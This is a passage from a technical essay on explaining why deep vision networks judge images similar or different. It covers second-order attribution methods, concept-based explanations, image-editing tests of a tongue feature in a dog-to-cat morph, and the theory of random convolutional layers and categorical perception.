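Suppose a unit computes 2p + 3q, where p and q are the values of two pixels. In the first image, p is 1 and q is 0, so the unit's value is 2. In the second, p is 0 and q is 1, so its value is 3. The unit contributes the product of these values, 6, to the unscaled similarity. Setting either p in the first image or q in the second to zero would remove this contribution, so an explanation of similarity has to credit pairs of features, one from each image. Researchers call this second-order attribution.

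*Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* (Eberle, Büttner and colleagues, 2020) introduces BiLRP, which computes scores for such pairs when similarity is a dot product between two codes. It builds on layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts with the value of one unit and divides it among the units below, roughly in proportion to what each contributed. Repeating this down to the image gives each pixel a score. BiLRP does this in both images for every unit of the chosen layer. For each unit, it multiplies each pixel score from one image by each pixel score from the other, then adds up the products for each pair of pixels across units. In a ReLU network with zero biases, the pair scores add up exactly to the dot product.

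Two images of 32,400 pixels each have more than a billion pixel pairs. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024), which applies BiLRP to other learned codes, therefore combines pixels into patches. With 400 patches per image, there are 160,000 pairs. The paper also leaves scores close to zero out of the drawing.

Eberle and colleagues first tested BiLRP on a problem whose answer they knew. They trained a network to count the matching digits in two six-digit sequences, and BiLRP identified the matches better than three simpler methods. They then applied it to VGG-16, a classifier trained on ImageNet. The similarity between two pictures of animals came from a small white calf at the side of one picture, though a viewer would expect it to come from the large animals. In neighbouring frames of a golf video, part of the similarity came from a small red object in the grass. The most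 conspicuous thing in a picture therefore need not account for the distance, so the tongue might not either.

The explanation also depends on the layer. For pairs of faces, similarity at layer 31, the last before the classifier, depended on a few features such as the eyes or nose, while similarity at layer 17 depended on more of the face. To check this, Eberle and colleagues trained probes to identify 605 people, which were 62% accurate at layer 17 and 19% accurate at layer 31. A single map for the whole network would not have shown this loss, so we need a separate map of the tongue example for each layer.

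Later methods replace LRP with other ways of assigning credit. *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions* (2024) uses integrated Jacobians to study CLIP, a model that gives a picture and its caption similar codes. The method moves each input gradually from an uninformative reference, such as a black image, to the real input and averages the encoder's sensitivity along the way. *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (2026) adopts the method because a similarity score alone is not enough to predict human perception. The choice of reference matters because a pixel's score is proportional to its difference from the reference. With a black reference, a black pixel scores zero, so the dark inside of an open mouth would receive almost no credit.

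FIxLIP, from Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, needs no access to the inside of the model. It hides random selections of image patches and words, records the similarity each time, and fits a formula with one term for each piece and one for each pair:

similarity ≈ e₀ + Σ eᵢ + Σ eᵢⱼ

The sums include only the pieces left visible. With 196 image patches and 30 text tokens, the pieces form 25,425 pairs. Heavily masked images no longer resemble anything the model has learned from, so Baniecki and colleagues can set the probability p that each piece stays visible. Setting p above 0.5 gives more weight to lightly masked inputs.

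Any of these methods could help explain a difference between two images. Half the squared distance between the scaled codes is ½ û · û + ½ v̂ · v̂ − û · v̂, so a researcher could explain the three dot products separately and combine the scores. The result would still depend on the method's propagation rule, reference image or masks, so if two methods disagree about the tongue, their maps alone can't show which is right.

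### Concepts in place of regions

A heatmap over the mouth doesn't show which property of the mouth matters, such as its colour, the shape of the tongue, or the gap between the jaws. *Explaining Image Similarity with Automatically Extracted Concept Activation Vectors* (Roberts, Bevandić and colleagues, July 2026) divides similarity among concepts instead of places in the image.

The researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds each code from a limited number of active components. They treat each component's direction in the space of codes as a concept, which they interpret by looking at the image crops that activate it most. To measure a concept's importance for a pair of images, they subtract it from the first image's code and record how much the similarity drops. They then do the same for the second image and add the two drops.

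Suppose one shirt's code is 2 × stripes + 1 × collar and another's is 3 × stripes, where the stripes and collar directions are perpendicular and have length 1. The dot product of the codes is 6. Removing stripes from either code lowers it to 0, a drop of 6 each time, so stripes have an importance of 6 + 6 = 12. Removing the collar changes nothing, so its importance is 0. When similarity is measured by the dot product and the codes are rebuilt perfectly, the importances always add up to twice the similarity, as they do here.

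On a collection of clothing photographs, the method found concepts for stripes and necklines, and one that seemed to reflect the contrast between garment and background. A simple formula could also recover the cosine similarity from the importances. With 1,500 concepts, the formula explained 94% of the variation on average across six networks, compared with 73% for a method based on blurring. But the result depends on the number of concepts. With 2,000, the formula did worse than always guessing the average, perhaps largely because it had to fit 2,000 numbers to about 2,400 training pairs.

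The method works less well for dissimilarity. Roberts and colleagues compared two collages of four small pictures each. The collages shared two pictures and differed in the other two, with a truck in one where the other had a car. Removing the truck concept lowered the similarity, though it should have had little effect or even raised it, because only one collage had a truck. Trucks and cars share wheels, windows and other simple features, so the truck had been making the collages more alike. Because of this overlap, they left concepts behind dissimilarity out of their test of how removing a concept affects the score. They attribute the problem partly to their small dictionary of ten concepts but expect it to occur elsewhere too.

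A tongue's pink may also occur on a nose or inside an ear, and its curved edge resembles other curved edges, so removing a "tongue" concept could remove something that both pictures contain. The experiments also used codes from near the end of each network, so an early layer would need its own autoencoder. The method changes the code instead of the picture, and nobody knows what image would correspond to the altered code, so a researcher has to edit the photograph to measure the effect of a real tongue.

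### Removing the tongue

Szandała (2021) examined a question similar to the tongue question, using three photographs of wolves and one of a coyote. The program, *TorchPRISM*, reduces the channels of the last convolutional layer to their three main patterns of variation and displays these as colours. Szandała saw a patch of aquamarine at the mouth and suggested that the mouth could be the main difference between the animals. This suggestion was based on looking at the pictures, and editing the photographs could have tested it.

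In the invented continuum from the previous section, image 2 has a tongue and image 3 does not. A test of the tongue's effect would go as follows:

1. Remove the tongue from image 2 and leave all other pixels alone.
2. Add the tongue to image 3, and then to pictures of other animals.
3. As a control, alter an equal area elsewhere, such as the cheek, by the same pixel distance.
4. Recompute the distances in every layer, for the trained network and its untrained twin.

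The results might look like this (the numbers are again invented):

| Pair compared | Pixel distance | Early layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image 2 and image 3 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Image 2 without its tongue, and image 3 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Image 3 with and without an added tongue | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Image 3 with and without the cheek edit | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

Removing the tongue lowers the early layer's distance from 0.11 to 0.03, the level of an ordinary step on that continuum, so the tongue caused most of the peak, not the chin or fur. Adding the tongue to image 3 without the generator's other changes also produces a large distance. But the edit to the cheek has just as much effect, so this early layer responds to any local change of that size. The correct explanation would be that the tongue was the largest change, not that the layer detects tongues.

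If the cheek edit produced a distance of only 0.02, the layer would be more sensitive to something about the tongue than to an equal change to the cheek. Testing a pink patch without the tongue's shape and a grey patch with it would then help separate the effect of the tongue's colour from that of its outline.

If removing the tongue only reduced the distance to 0.08, most of the peak would come from something else, perhaps the open jaw. If the distance stayed at 0.11, the tongue explanation would be wrong for that layer. If removing the tongue lowered the distance but adding it to other animals had little effect, that would suggest that the response depends on the surroundings, such as the contrast between pink and a dark mouth. A change in the late layer would show that the tongue affected that layer, but not that it counted towards either class. The effects of removing and adding a tongue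 need not match, because cosine distances aren't additive and the same pixels can have different effects in different pictures.

*Explainable Face Recognition* (Williford, May and Byrne, 2020) set a large-scale precedent with an "inpainting game" that used 3,648 sets of pictures of 95 people. In each set, software repainted one part of a face, such as the nose, eyebrows or mouth, and left the rest unchanged. Only the repainted part could distinguish the altered face from the original, so a good explanation method had to point to it.

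In one case where only the nose differed, units in the early layers picked out small, well-defined spots. Units in the middle layers corresponded to parts of the face, and units in the late layers to the whole nose and eyes. An edit of known extent therefore also shows how precisely each layer's map can locate a change.

However, Williford and colleagues chose their repainted faces partly because the repainting lowered a particular network's match score. This suits a test of explanation methods, but choosing tongues the same way would exaggerate how much tongues matter in general.

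The pictures need to be chosen as carefully as the edits. *Representational Difference Explanations* (2025) compares two sets of codes. For each image, it ranks all the others from nearest to farthest in each set. It gives most weight to images that are near neighbours in one set but not in the other, so a move from rank 1 to 101 counts for more than one from 500 to 600. Comparing an early layer with a late one in this way could find many pairs of images that only the early layer separates. Some pairs might show the same kind of dog with and without its tongue showing, and others might show that collars or shadows have the same effect.

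### New differences created by the edit

Any edit that removes the tongue also changes something else in the image. A grey rectangle over the mouth adds four straight edges, and early filters respond strongly to edges. So the masked image 2 might be farther from image 3 than the original was, even if the tongue had caused the whole peak.

Covering part of an image can also produce abnormal codes in deeper layers. In the collage experiment, Roberts and colleagues scored altered codes by their distance from their nearest neighbours among the original codes, so a higher score means a less normal code. For ResNet-50, a common image classifier, the score was 1.32 after covering a picture with black, 1.27 with grey and 2.08 with random pixels. Subtracting the concept directly from the code gave 0.86.

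The least harmful way to fill the gap depends on the network. Heavy blur was the least harmful pixel edit for one of the six networks, DINOv2, and the second most harmful for another, SigLIP. Williford and colleagues got better results on their benchmark with blurred patches than with grey ones. An effect that appears with only one kind of fill is probably due more to the fill than to the tongue.

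One remedy is to cover the same area of both images with the same patch. The patch's interior and the position of its edges are then the same in both images, which removes most of the difference that masking only one image would create. The comparison still isn't perfect, because the fur next to the patch may differ, and a strong response shared by both images slightly lowers the cosine distance.

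Inpainting avoids the rectangle by painting a plausible mouth in place of the tongue, but it may also introduce new differences by closing the lips, smoothing the fur or shifting the shadow under the chin. We can estimate their effect by having the same software repaint a mouth with no tongue showing, then measuring the distance between the original and the repainted version. If this sham edit moves the early layer by 0.02, a change of 0.08 from removing a real tongue is convincing, but a change of 0.03 is not. We also need to measure the sham edit's effect at every layer, because fur that looks natural to a person may have a texture that early filters detect.

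### Black bears and brown bears

SUMMIT, an interactive program by Hohman, Park and colleagues (2019), summarizes how InceptionV1, another ImageNet classifier, processes all the images of a class. For each image and layer, the program finds every channel's maximum activation and records the few channels with the highest values. Channels that appear often in these records become the nodes of a graph. The program links each node to the channels in the layer below that contribute most to it, then uses a ranking algorithm to select the most important part of the graph.

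To compare black bears with brown bears, Hohman and colleagues looked for nodes and links that the two graphs shared. At mixed4c, the fifth of the nine layers they studied, the classes had many features in common. Closer to the output, the graphs diverged. There were separate channels for black and brown fur and for the faces of the two bears, though some channels still responded to bears in general. Hohman and colleagues concluded that the network appears to tell the classes apart by colour, as a person might.

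This explains a difference between classes in terms of features, and it draws on far more images than a single continuum. But the graphs record only which channels are often among the most strongly activated. A channel that responds somewhat more to brown bears than to black ones can appear in both graphs and count as shared, so the shared features at mixed4c don't prove that the layer responds to both classes in the same way. Channels can also activate strongly for reasons unrelated to the class. Hohman and colleagues found five that responded to things such as the frame of the image, and had to exclude them.

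A graph also does not separate the animal from its usual surroundings. For the tench, a fish, the program found channels for fingers and people, because most of the training photographs show somebody holding the catch. Fur colour could likewise be correlated with a type of forest or a time of day. Recolouring many brown bears black, with their outlines and backgrounds unchanged, would test the explanation directly. If the later codes moved towards those of black bears, and an equally large change to the background colour had no such effect, fur colour would be a cause of the difference.

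## Why the first convolutional layers follow the input

A tongue of 25×25 pixels takes up just under 2% of a 180×180 photograph. Units in the first convolutional layer of the cat and dog network cover 3×3 pixels each, so the tongue can affect only the units at 27×27 positions, or 2.3% of the layer. In the second layer, where units cover 5×5 pixels, it can affect 2.6%. The other units produce the same values with or without the tongue, because no pixel in their receptive fields has changed.

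A first-layer unit's response depends only on the pixels in its patch and the filter's weights, so the same patch of pink produces the same response on a tongue, a nose or a collar. Training could make a filter less sensitive to the pink of tongues, but the layer applies the same weights at every position, so the filter would also become less sensitive to that pink everywhere else. This change is also largely unnecessary, because a later layer can remove the pink's effect with a weight of zero.

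This explains why an early layer's code changes when a tongue appears, but not why it changes less when a dog turns into a cat, even though that alters the fur, ears and muzzle. The answer depends on how the layer converts differences between pixels into distances between codes, which mathematicians have worked out for filters with random weights.

### Distances after a layer of random filters

*A Johnson–Lindenstrauss Framework for Randomly Initialized CNNs* (Nachum, Hazła and colleagues, 2021) studies a single convolutional layer whose weights are drawn independently from a bell curve centred on zero, which is a good model for the first layer of an untrained twin. It compares the cosine similarity of two images, ρ_in, with that of their codes after the layer, ρ_out.

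Without ReLU, the two similarities are almost equal. Take a random filter's responses to a patch of the first image and to the same patch of the second, and multiply them. Averaged over random filters, this product is proportional to the dot product of the two patches. Adding up the products over all positions and many filters therefore recovers the dot product of the whole images. This is a convolutional version of the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a theorem that random linear maps nearly preserve the distances between points if the output has enough dimensions. *Robust and Generalizable Visual Representation Learning via Random Convolutions* (2020) applies the same reasoning to each patch to explain why the shapes in a picture survive a random convolution.

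ReLU brings the codes closer together. It leaves no negative values, so two codes can no longer point in opposite directions, and smaller angles shrink too. For two patches with similarity ρ, the average similarity of the responses after ReLU is

R̂(ρ) = [√(1 − ρ²) + (π − arccos ρ) ρ] / π

with the angle arccos ρ in radians. Some values show how the contraction varies:

| Patch similarity ρ | R̂(ρ) | Distance before, 1 − ρ | Distance after, 1 − R̂(ρ) |
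|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.990 | 0.010 | 0.0097 |
| 0.9 | 0.910 | 0.100 | 0.090 |
| 0.5 | 0.609 | 0.500 | 0.391 |
| 0 | 0.318 | 1.000 | 0.682 |
| −1 | 0 | 2.000 | 1.000 |

The distance between two nearly identical patches stays about the same, while the distance between two unrelated patches shrinks by about a third.

Earlier work, including *Deep Neural Networks with Random Gaussian Weights* (2015), had studied this contraction in fully connected layers, where the function applies once, to the similarity of the whole images. In a convolutional layer it applies separately to each patch:

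ρ_out ≈ Σₚ ‖xₚ‖ ‖yₚ‖ R̂(ρₚ) / (r² ‖x‖ ‖y‖)

Here xₚ and yₚ are the patches at position p in the two images, ρₚ is their similarity, and r is the width of the filter. The r² appears because each pixel belongs to r² patches. Bright patches have greater lengths, so they count for more. The right-hand side is an average over random filters, and the actual similarity gets closer to it as the number of filters grows.

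Nachum and colleagues proved that this average always lies within certain bounds:

max(ρ_in, 0) ≤ average ρ_out ≤ (1 + ρ_in) / 2

If both distances are one minus a cosine similarity and ρ_in isn't negative, the expected layer distance is therefore between 50% and 100% of the pixel distance. The range is narrower for raw pixels. They have no negative values, so no patch similarity can fall below 0, and the table shows that ReLU then removes at most 32% of a patch's distance. The patch formula then puts the layer distance between 68% and 100% of the pixel distance.

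If one step has at least 1.5 times the pixel distance of another, it must on average also have the larger distance after a random first layer, whatever the pictures show. In the invented continuum from dog to cat, the pixel distance was 0.08 where the tongue disappeared and 0.02 at every other step, including the one across the class boundary. A random layer would turn the 0.08 into something between 0.055 and 0.08, and each 0.02 into something between 0.014 and 0.02, so the distance would peak where the tongue disappeared even without training.

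### Why photographs keep their geometry

Real photographs lie close to the upper end of that range. Nachum and colleagues passed 200 random pairs of images from each of three collections (grayscale clothing, small colour pictures, and ImageNet) through a random layer with 100 filters and ReLU. The similarity after the layer almost equalled the similarity before it, and a line fitted to the results had a slope of 0.97. Pairs of correlated random-noise images followed the curve R̂ instead, as they would in a fully connected layer.

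The first convolutional layers follow the input because photographs contain large areas of nearly uniform brightness, much bigger than a filter. Suppose that every pixel is either black (0) or white (1). If a patch is entirely white in both images, its similarity is 1, and R̂(1) is also 1. If it is entirely black in either image, its length there is 0, so it adds nothing to the sum, just as its pixels add nothing to the dot product of the images. The layer can change the similarity only through patches that contain some white in both images but are not entirely white in both. These patches lie along the edges of the area where the white shapes overlap.

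For two white rectangles that overlap by e×f pixels, a 3×3 filter has 4(e + f) such positions. Dividing that number by ‖x‖‖y‖ gives the largest possible change in similarity. Two 100×100-pixel squares with an 80×80 overlap have a similarity of 6,400/10,000 = 0.64, and 640 positions lie along the edges of the overlap. The similarity can therefore rise by at most 640/10,000 = 0.064. At twice the resolution, the number of edge positions doubles but the areas quadruple, so the limit falls to 0.032.

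Colour can break this pattern. An entirely red image and an entirely green one have a similarity of 0, but a random layer with ReLU raises it to 1/π, or about 0.318, even though both images are uniform. Few photographs come close to this case, because their red, green and blue channels are usually much alike. Across 10,000 ImageNet photographs, Nachum and colleagues found an average angle of about 12.5° between two channels and a difference of about 9% in their lengths.

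### A small change against a change everywhere

The patch formula lets us compare a tongue with a slight change to the whole picture. If all patches have the same length, the pixel distance is the average of 1 − ρₚ over the patches, and the expected layer distance is the average of 1 − R̂(ρₚ).

| Change | Similarity of the changed patches | Pixel distance | Expected layer distance |
|---|---|---|---|
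| 2% of patches change completely | 0 | 0.020 | 0.0136 |
| Every patch changes slightly | 0.99 | 0.0100 | 0.0097 |
| 2% of patches change substantially | 0.4 | 0.012 | 0.0091 |

The complete change to 2% of the patches has twice the pixel distance of the slight change to all of them. ReLU reduces this ratio to 1.4 for the layer distance. A tongue can therefore affect the layer more than a change that covers the whole animal but is slight in each patch.

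The change in the last row has a larger pixel distance than the slight change everywhere, but a smaller layer distance, because ReLU contracts large differences more than small ones. When two changes have similar pixel distances, even a random layer can rank them in a different order than pixel distance does.

A similarity of 0 is also an extreme assumption, because with raw pixels it would require something like pure red turning into pure green. A pink with red, green and blue values of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.6 has a similarity of 0.97 to any grey. Turning 2% of the patches from grey to this pink, without changing their lengths, would give a pixel distance of about 0.0006, far less than the slight change everywhere would give.

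A change in brightness can produce a much larger distance. Suppose that 2% of the patches are black in one picture, like the inside of a mouth, and as bright as the rest of the photograph in the other. The pixel distance is then 1 − √0.98, or 0.0101. The layer distance is the same, because patches that are black in one image add nothing to the sum, so there is nothing for ReLU to contract. This is slightly more than the 0.0097 for the change everywhere. A light tongue against a dark mouth is therefore more likely to produce a large distance in the early layers than a pink tongue against grey fur of similar brightness.

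The calculation can't show what happened in the actual morphs, because their patches were unequal and their changes varied in size. But Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal found that the pixel distance itself was greatest at the tongue, and a random layer would largely reproduce that peak.

### Colour and class in trained filters

Random filters do not depend on class labels, as *Mathematics of Deep Learning* (2017) points out, but training may determine which angles between images a network distorts. If training made the first layers distort angles in ways that emphasised class differences, the results for random filters would be a poor guide to trained ones.

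Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Trained CNNs by Indexing Neuron Selectivity*, looked for such preferences in VGG-M, an ImageNet classifier with five convolutional layers. For each filter, they collected the 100 image crops that activated it most. To measure colour selectivity, they averaged these crops, giving more weight to those with stronger activations, and calculated how far the main variation in the average departed from shades of grey. To measure class selectivity, they counted the number of classes, M, among the 100 crops and calculated

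class selectivity = (100 − M) / 99

The score is 1 when all of a filter's crops come from one class, 0.61 when they come from 40 classes, and 0 when they come from 100.

By these measures, 40% of the filters in the first layer and 30% in the second were selective for colour, compared with around 20% in deeper layers. Class selectivity increased with depth. Rafegas and colleagues report none in the shallow layers. Only 5% of filters in the third layer were quite selective, while more than half of those in the fifth scored above 0.6. The averaged crops showed edges of various orientations and colours in the first layer, and textures, blobs, bars and curves in the second.

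The same paper mentions an exception, a second-layer filter that was highly selective for digital clocks. Units in VGG-M's second layer cover 27×27 pixels, which may be enough for part of a clock's display. Units in the second layer of the cat and dog network cover only 5×5 pixels.

Colour also helps the classifier. When Rafegas and colleagues converted test images to grayscale, VGG-M's error rate rose from 27.5% to 51.1%. Some of that increase may have occurred because the network was trained on colour images. Still, a first layer that discarded colour would probably remove information that later layers need, even if it also made the network less sensitive to tongues.

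Training changes how early units respond to colour. *How Convolutional Neural Network Architecture Biases Learned Opponency and Colour Tuning* (2020) compared trained networks with random ones. In networks with a narrow bottleneck layer, training produced a simple colour code, in which extreme red, green or blue values excited or inhibited units the most. This seemed to help later layers respond to very specific hues. Training can therefore make an early layer more sensitive to some colours than expected from pixel distance, without making it respond to the image's class.

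### Class selectivity left over from early training

*On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues, 2023) found class-selective units in the early and intermediate layers of ResNet-50. Its index compares a unit's average activation for the class that activates it most with its average for all the other classes. A unit that averages 3 for that class and 1 for the rest scores (3 − 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.5. A unit that responds to green could score above zero because frogs often sit among leaves, without recognizing anything as complex as an animal.

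The index rose sharply throughout the network during the first few passes through the training images. It then fell quickly in the early and intermediate layers but stayed high in the last group of layers. Ranadive and colleagues tested how much the network's accuracy depended on class-selective units by setting their outputs to zero. In the trained network, removing the most class-selective units reduced accuracy less than removing random units in the early and intermediate layers, but more in the last group of layers.

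Penalizing the selectivity from the start of training made the network significantly less accurate, but penalizing it only from the fifth pass onwards made little difference. Ranadive and colleagues therefore think the class-selective units that remain in early layers are left over from a brief phase of training. The cat and dog networks went through their photographs 100 times, so any similar phase would have ended long before they were measured. However, ResNet-50 has shortcuts that carry early responses directly to later layers, which may have encouraged early units to become class-selective. Nobody has checked whether the cat and dog networks had such a phase.

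For the cat and dog question, the class selectivity of a few units matters less than how well the whole layer separates the classes. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal's categoricality index measures this separation. The first convolutional layers of VGG16 scored about the same on it as those of a network with random weights.

### Rebuilding the picture from an early code

We can also find out what an early layer keeps by rebuilding the image from the layer's code. *Depth and Representation in Vision Models* (Badger, 2022) starts from random pixels and adjusts them step by step until the layer's code for the new image closely matches its code for the original. If the code contains enough detail, the new image will look like the original.

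Badger used a photograph of a dalmatian because the spots show whether fine detail is preserved. In a trained ResNet-50, images rebuilt from the first three groups of layers had the dog's exact pattern of spots, while those rebuilt from the last two showed a dog with different spots. The early layers therefore preserve detail that is irrelevant to the breed, such as how a dalmatian's spots are arranged.

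Training on natural photographs can make early layers preserve the input better, rather than making them more selective about class. Images rebuilt from the early layers of a trained ResNet-50 were clearer than those from an untrained one, including for a picture of a Tesla coil, which isn't one of the ImageNet classes. Badger suggests that the edge-like filters learned in the first layers counteract the blurring caused by pooling and by filters that move more than one pixel at a time. When Badger instead trained the network on images of pure noise with random labels, the first layer didn't learn such filters, and the images rebuilt from the third and fourth groups of layers were less clear than those from the untrained network.

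But a good reconstruction doesn't imply a large neural distance. In *Readout Representation*, Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025) added noise to the codes of 64 photographs. In the lower and middle layers of VGG19, they could still reconstruct the photographs accurately after moving the codes a distance of 0.7, measured as one minus the correlation. So codes that are far apart can yield nearly the same picture. Reconstruction shows that the spots, or a tongue, are still present in the code, but the distance between two codes depends on how strongly the units respond to those features.

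### The same pattern in thousands of images

The tongue appeared in only two continua, but in larger experiments early layers followed changes of detail in general. In *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data*, Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart (2024) made new versions of 10,000 ImageNet photographs by adding noise to each one and then removing it with a diffusion model, a generator that turns noise into plausible images. With a little noise, only small details changed. Beyond a certain amount, the class usually changed abruptly, but parts of the original often remained, as when a dog became a jaguar with the dog's paws and ears.

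Sclocchi and colleagues then compared the layer codes of the original and new images in ConvNeXt, a convolutional classifier. As the noise increased, the early layers changed first, and their similarity to the original fell smoothly. The similarity of the final class scores dropped sharply around the point where the class changed. Beyond that point, the early layers were the most similar to the original because they still responded to the surviving paws, ears and colours. ResNets of various sizes behaved the same way.

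In this experiment, Sclocchi and colleagues centred and rescaled every activation using its average and spread across 50,000 photographs. A strong response shared by all images therefore can't explain the early layers' high similarity, whereas it could with plain neural distance.

In *Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations* (January 2026), Mahaut and Baroni compared ConvNeXt with three transformers. From 2,000 photographs, they picked the 100 with the highest values, the 100 in the middle and the 100 with the lowest values for each of three properties: the proportion of pixels on edges, the balance of red and blue, and the roughness of the texture. This gave nine low-level categories, some of which overlapped. They then found each image's ten nearest neighbours in an early, a middle and a late layer, and counted how many shared at least one category with that image.

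If the images were arranged at random, about 15.2% of neighbours would share a category. In the early layers of all four models, more than 48% did. The late layers differed according to what the models had learned to do:

| Model | Design | Training task | Low-level matches in late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | Convolutional | Naming the class | Fall significantly |
| ViT | Transformer | Naming the class | Fall significantly |
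| DINOv2 | Transformer | Learning without labels | Remain high |
| iGPT | Transformer | Predicting the next pixel | Remain high, after a peak of 51% in the middle |

Colour mattered in the early layers of every model, and most of all in iGPT, which relied much less on edges and texture. For instance, the neighbours of a dog photograph in the early layers all had green natural backgrounds, often a lawn. The categories describe whole pictures, though, so the study doesn't test sensitivity to a local detail such as a tongue.

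Results for transformers suggest that small convolutional filters aren't the only reason why early layers follow the input. A transformer can combine information from distant parts of an image even in its early layers, yet the early layers of some transformers still respond mainly to local detail. For *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), people labelled 6,600 features from all the layers of three transformers. The early features mostly responded to simple patterns, such as colours and lines, within single patches of the grid into which the model divides the image. One of them responded to L-shaped corners, but only when the whole corner fitted inside one patch.

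### Where the theory of random filters stops applying

If a trained layer's distance falls outside the random-filter bounds of 68% to 100% of the raw pixel distance, its weights, biases or preprocessing must differ materially from the assumptions behind those bounds. The invented early layer in the continuum had a distance of 0.11 at the tongue, where the pixel distance was 0.08. A random layer with many filters would be very unlikely to increase the distance like this, but a layer of edge filters could.

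The weights of an edge filter often add up to zero, as do the −1, 0 and 1 in each row of the filter described at the start. The output of such a filter depends only on the variation within a patch, not on its average brightness. The two-pixel patches (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6) have a similarity of 0.92, because both are mostly an even grey. Subtracting the average of 0.5 leaves (0.1, −0.1) and (−0.1, 0.1), which have a similarity of −1. For random filters whose weights add up to zero, the expected distance after ReLU is therefore 1, compared with a pixel distance of 0.08.

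Nachum and colleagues found that requiring each random filter's weights to sum to zero made codes move apart from layer to layer instead of closer together. Adding batch normalization, which recentres and rescales the activations between layers, had the same effect. An early layer with many edge filters would thus give more weight to the outline of a tongue and less to its even pink interior. It would still follow the input, but its distances would reflect changes in local contrast more than changes in brightness. Pixel distance would be a better comparison for such a layer if each patch's average brightness were subtracted first.

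Many classifiers preprocess images by subtracting an average from the pixel values, which makes some values negative. Patch similarities can then fall below 0, so the guaranteed minimum drops from 68% to 50% of the pixel distance. That distance has to be calculated from the preprocessed values. Nachum and colleagues note that this kind of preprocessing makes the contraction stronger. Their formula leaves out the biases and max pooling of the cat and dog network.

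The guarantee weakens with each further layer. ReLU outputs are never negative, so the 68% minimum applies again at the second layer, as a share of the first layer's distance. After two random layers, the expected distance could be from about 46% to 100% of the raw pixel distance. That range would apply to the second convolutional layer, the earliest that Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal plotted, if its filters were random. After six layers, the minimum would be about 10%, even without pooling. The theory could then guarantee the order of two steps only if their pixel distances differed by a factor of about ten.

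## What changes in deeper layers

In the cat and dog network, a tongue produces the largest distance in the first convolutional layers but hardly any in the last hidden layer. There, the change from dog to cat produces the largest distance. Both the architecture and training could cause this reversal, and comparing the network with an untrained network of the same architecture helps to separate their effects.

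### What the architecture does without training

Receptive fields widen in deeper layers, so a tongue can affect a larger share of the units. A tongue 25 pixels wide can affect 2.3% of the units in the first convolutional layer and about 10% in the sixth, where each unit covers 32×32 pixels. After global average pooling, it can affect all 64 values. But the deeper units also cover fur, ears and background, so the tongue makes up a smaller part of their input.

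Averaging can shrink the tongue's effect much more. The grid before the final averaging has 22×22 = 484 positions, and a 25-pixel tongue spans about three of them in each direction. Suppose that the tongue strongly raises one channel at those nine positions, while a change of fur slightly raises another channel over half the picture (the numbers are invented):

| Change | Positions affected | Rise at each | Sum of squared changes | Rise in the channel's average |
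|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tongue appears | 9 | 6 | 324 | 0.11 |
| Fur changes | 242 | 1 | 242 | 0.50 |

Before averaging, the tongue adds more than the fur to the squared distance between the codes, but after averaging, the fur adds about 20 times as much as the tongue, with no change in the weights. This happens because squaring emphasises a few large changes, whereas averaging emphasises changes that cover a large area.

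In the cat and dog network, only pooling, which has no trained weights, lies between the sixth convolutional layer and the 64 averages. The sixth layer's output still distinguished neighbouring images within a class, but the averages hardly did. Pooling therefore produced the last part of the reversal, although it acted on feature maps shaped by training.

Averaging removes information about position, among other things. If a filter for ears responds on the left of one picture and on the right of the next, its codes for the two pictures are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The neural distance between these codes is 1, but both have an average of 0.5.

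Averaging preserves a change of lighting across the whole picture as easily as a change of animal, so it doesn't specifically favour class differences. Even so, some class structure can appear without training. *Invariance of object detection in untrained deep neural networks* reports that responses in the fifth convolutional layer of an untrained network clustered by object class, while the raw images did not. The number of units selective for particular objects also grew with depth. Grouping by class in a deep layer is therefore not enough to show that training caused the grouping.

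### Why training favours the class boundary

Classifiers usually learn by reducing the cross-entropy, a penalty that is large when the network gives the correct class a low probability. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal show that the average penalty over all possible images equals a constant plus two costs. The decoding cost measures how far the output probabilities fall short of the best ones that the last hidden layer's code would allow. The coding cost is the information about the class that the code has lost:

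coding cost = I(class; image) − I(class; code)

Here, I is mutual information, the average amount by which knowing the image or its code reduces uncertainty about the class. For two equally common classes, it is at most ln 2, or about 0.69.

Suppose that images vary along a single feature x, which contains all the information about the class. For a layer with many units and little noise, the coding cost is then approximately

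½ ∫ [F_cat(x) / F_code(x)] P(x) dx

P(x) describes how common images with feature value x are, and F_code is the neural Fisher information, the code's sensitivity to small changes in x. F_cat is the categorical Fisher information, which measures how sensitive the class probabilities are to x. With two classes, and p(x) as the probability of cat,

F_cat(x) = p′(x)² / [p(x)(1 − p(x))]

F_cat depends on the images and their labels, not on the network. Where F_cat is large, a small change in the image matters a great deal for the class, so a code that is insensitive to that change hurts classification. Insensitivity does almost no harm where F_cat is close to zero.

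For example, let p(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−4x)). F_cat is then 4 at the boundary and about 0.16 where the probability of cat is 0.99. If images occur equally often at these two places and a layer has a total sensitivity of 200 to divide between them, the cost depends on the division as follows:

| F_code at the boundary | F_code inside the class | Coding cost |
|---|---|---|
| 33 | 167 | 0.030 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.010 |
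| 167 | 33 | 0.007 |
| 192 | 8 | 0.010 |

The best division makes the code five times as sensitive at the boundary as inside the class. The exact ratio depends on the constraint on the layer. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal find that the optimum is F_code = F_cat under one information-theoretic constraint, and that other constraints give other relationships. In each case F_code rises with F_cat, which is how learning to classify produces categorical perception.

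### A tongue that doesn't affect the class

Suppose the images vary in two features, ear shape and tongue visibility. If only ear shape affects the class probability, F_cat is zero in the tongue direction, so sensitivity to tongues does not reduce the coding cost.

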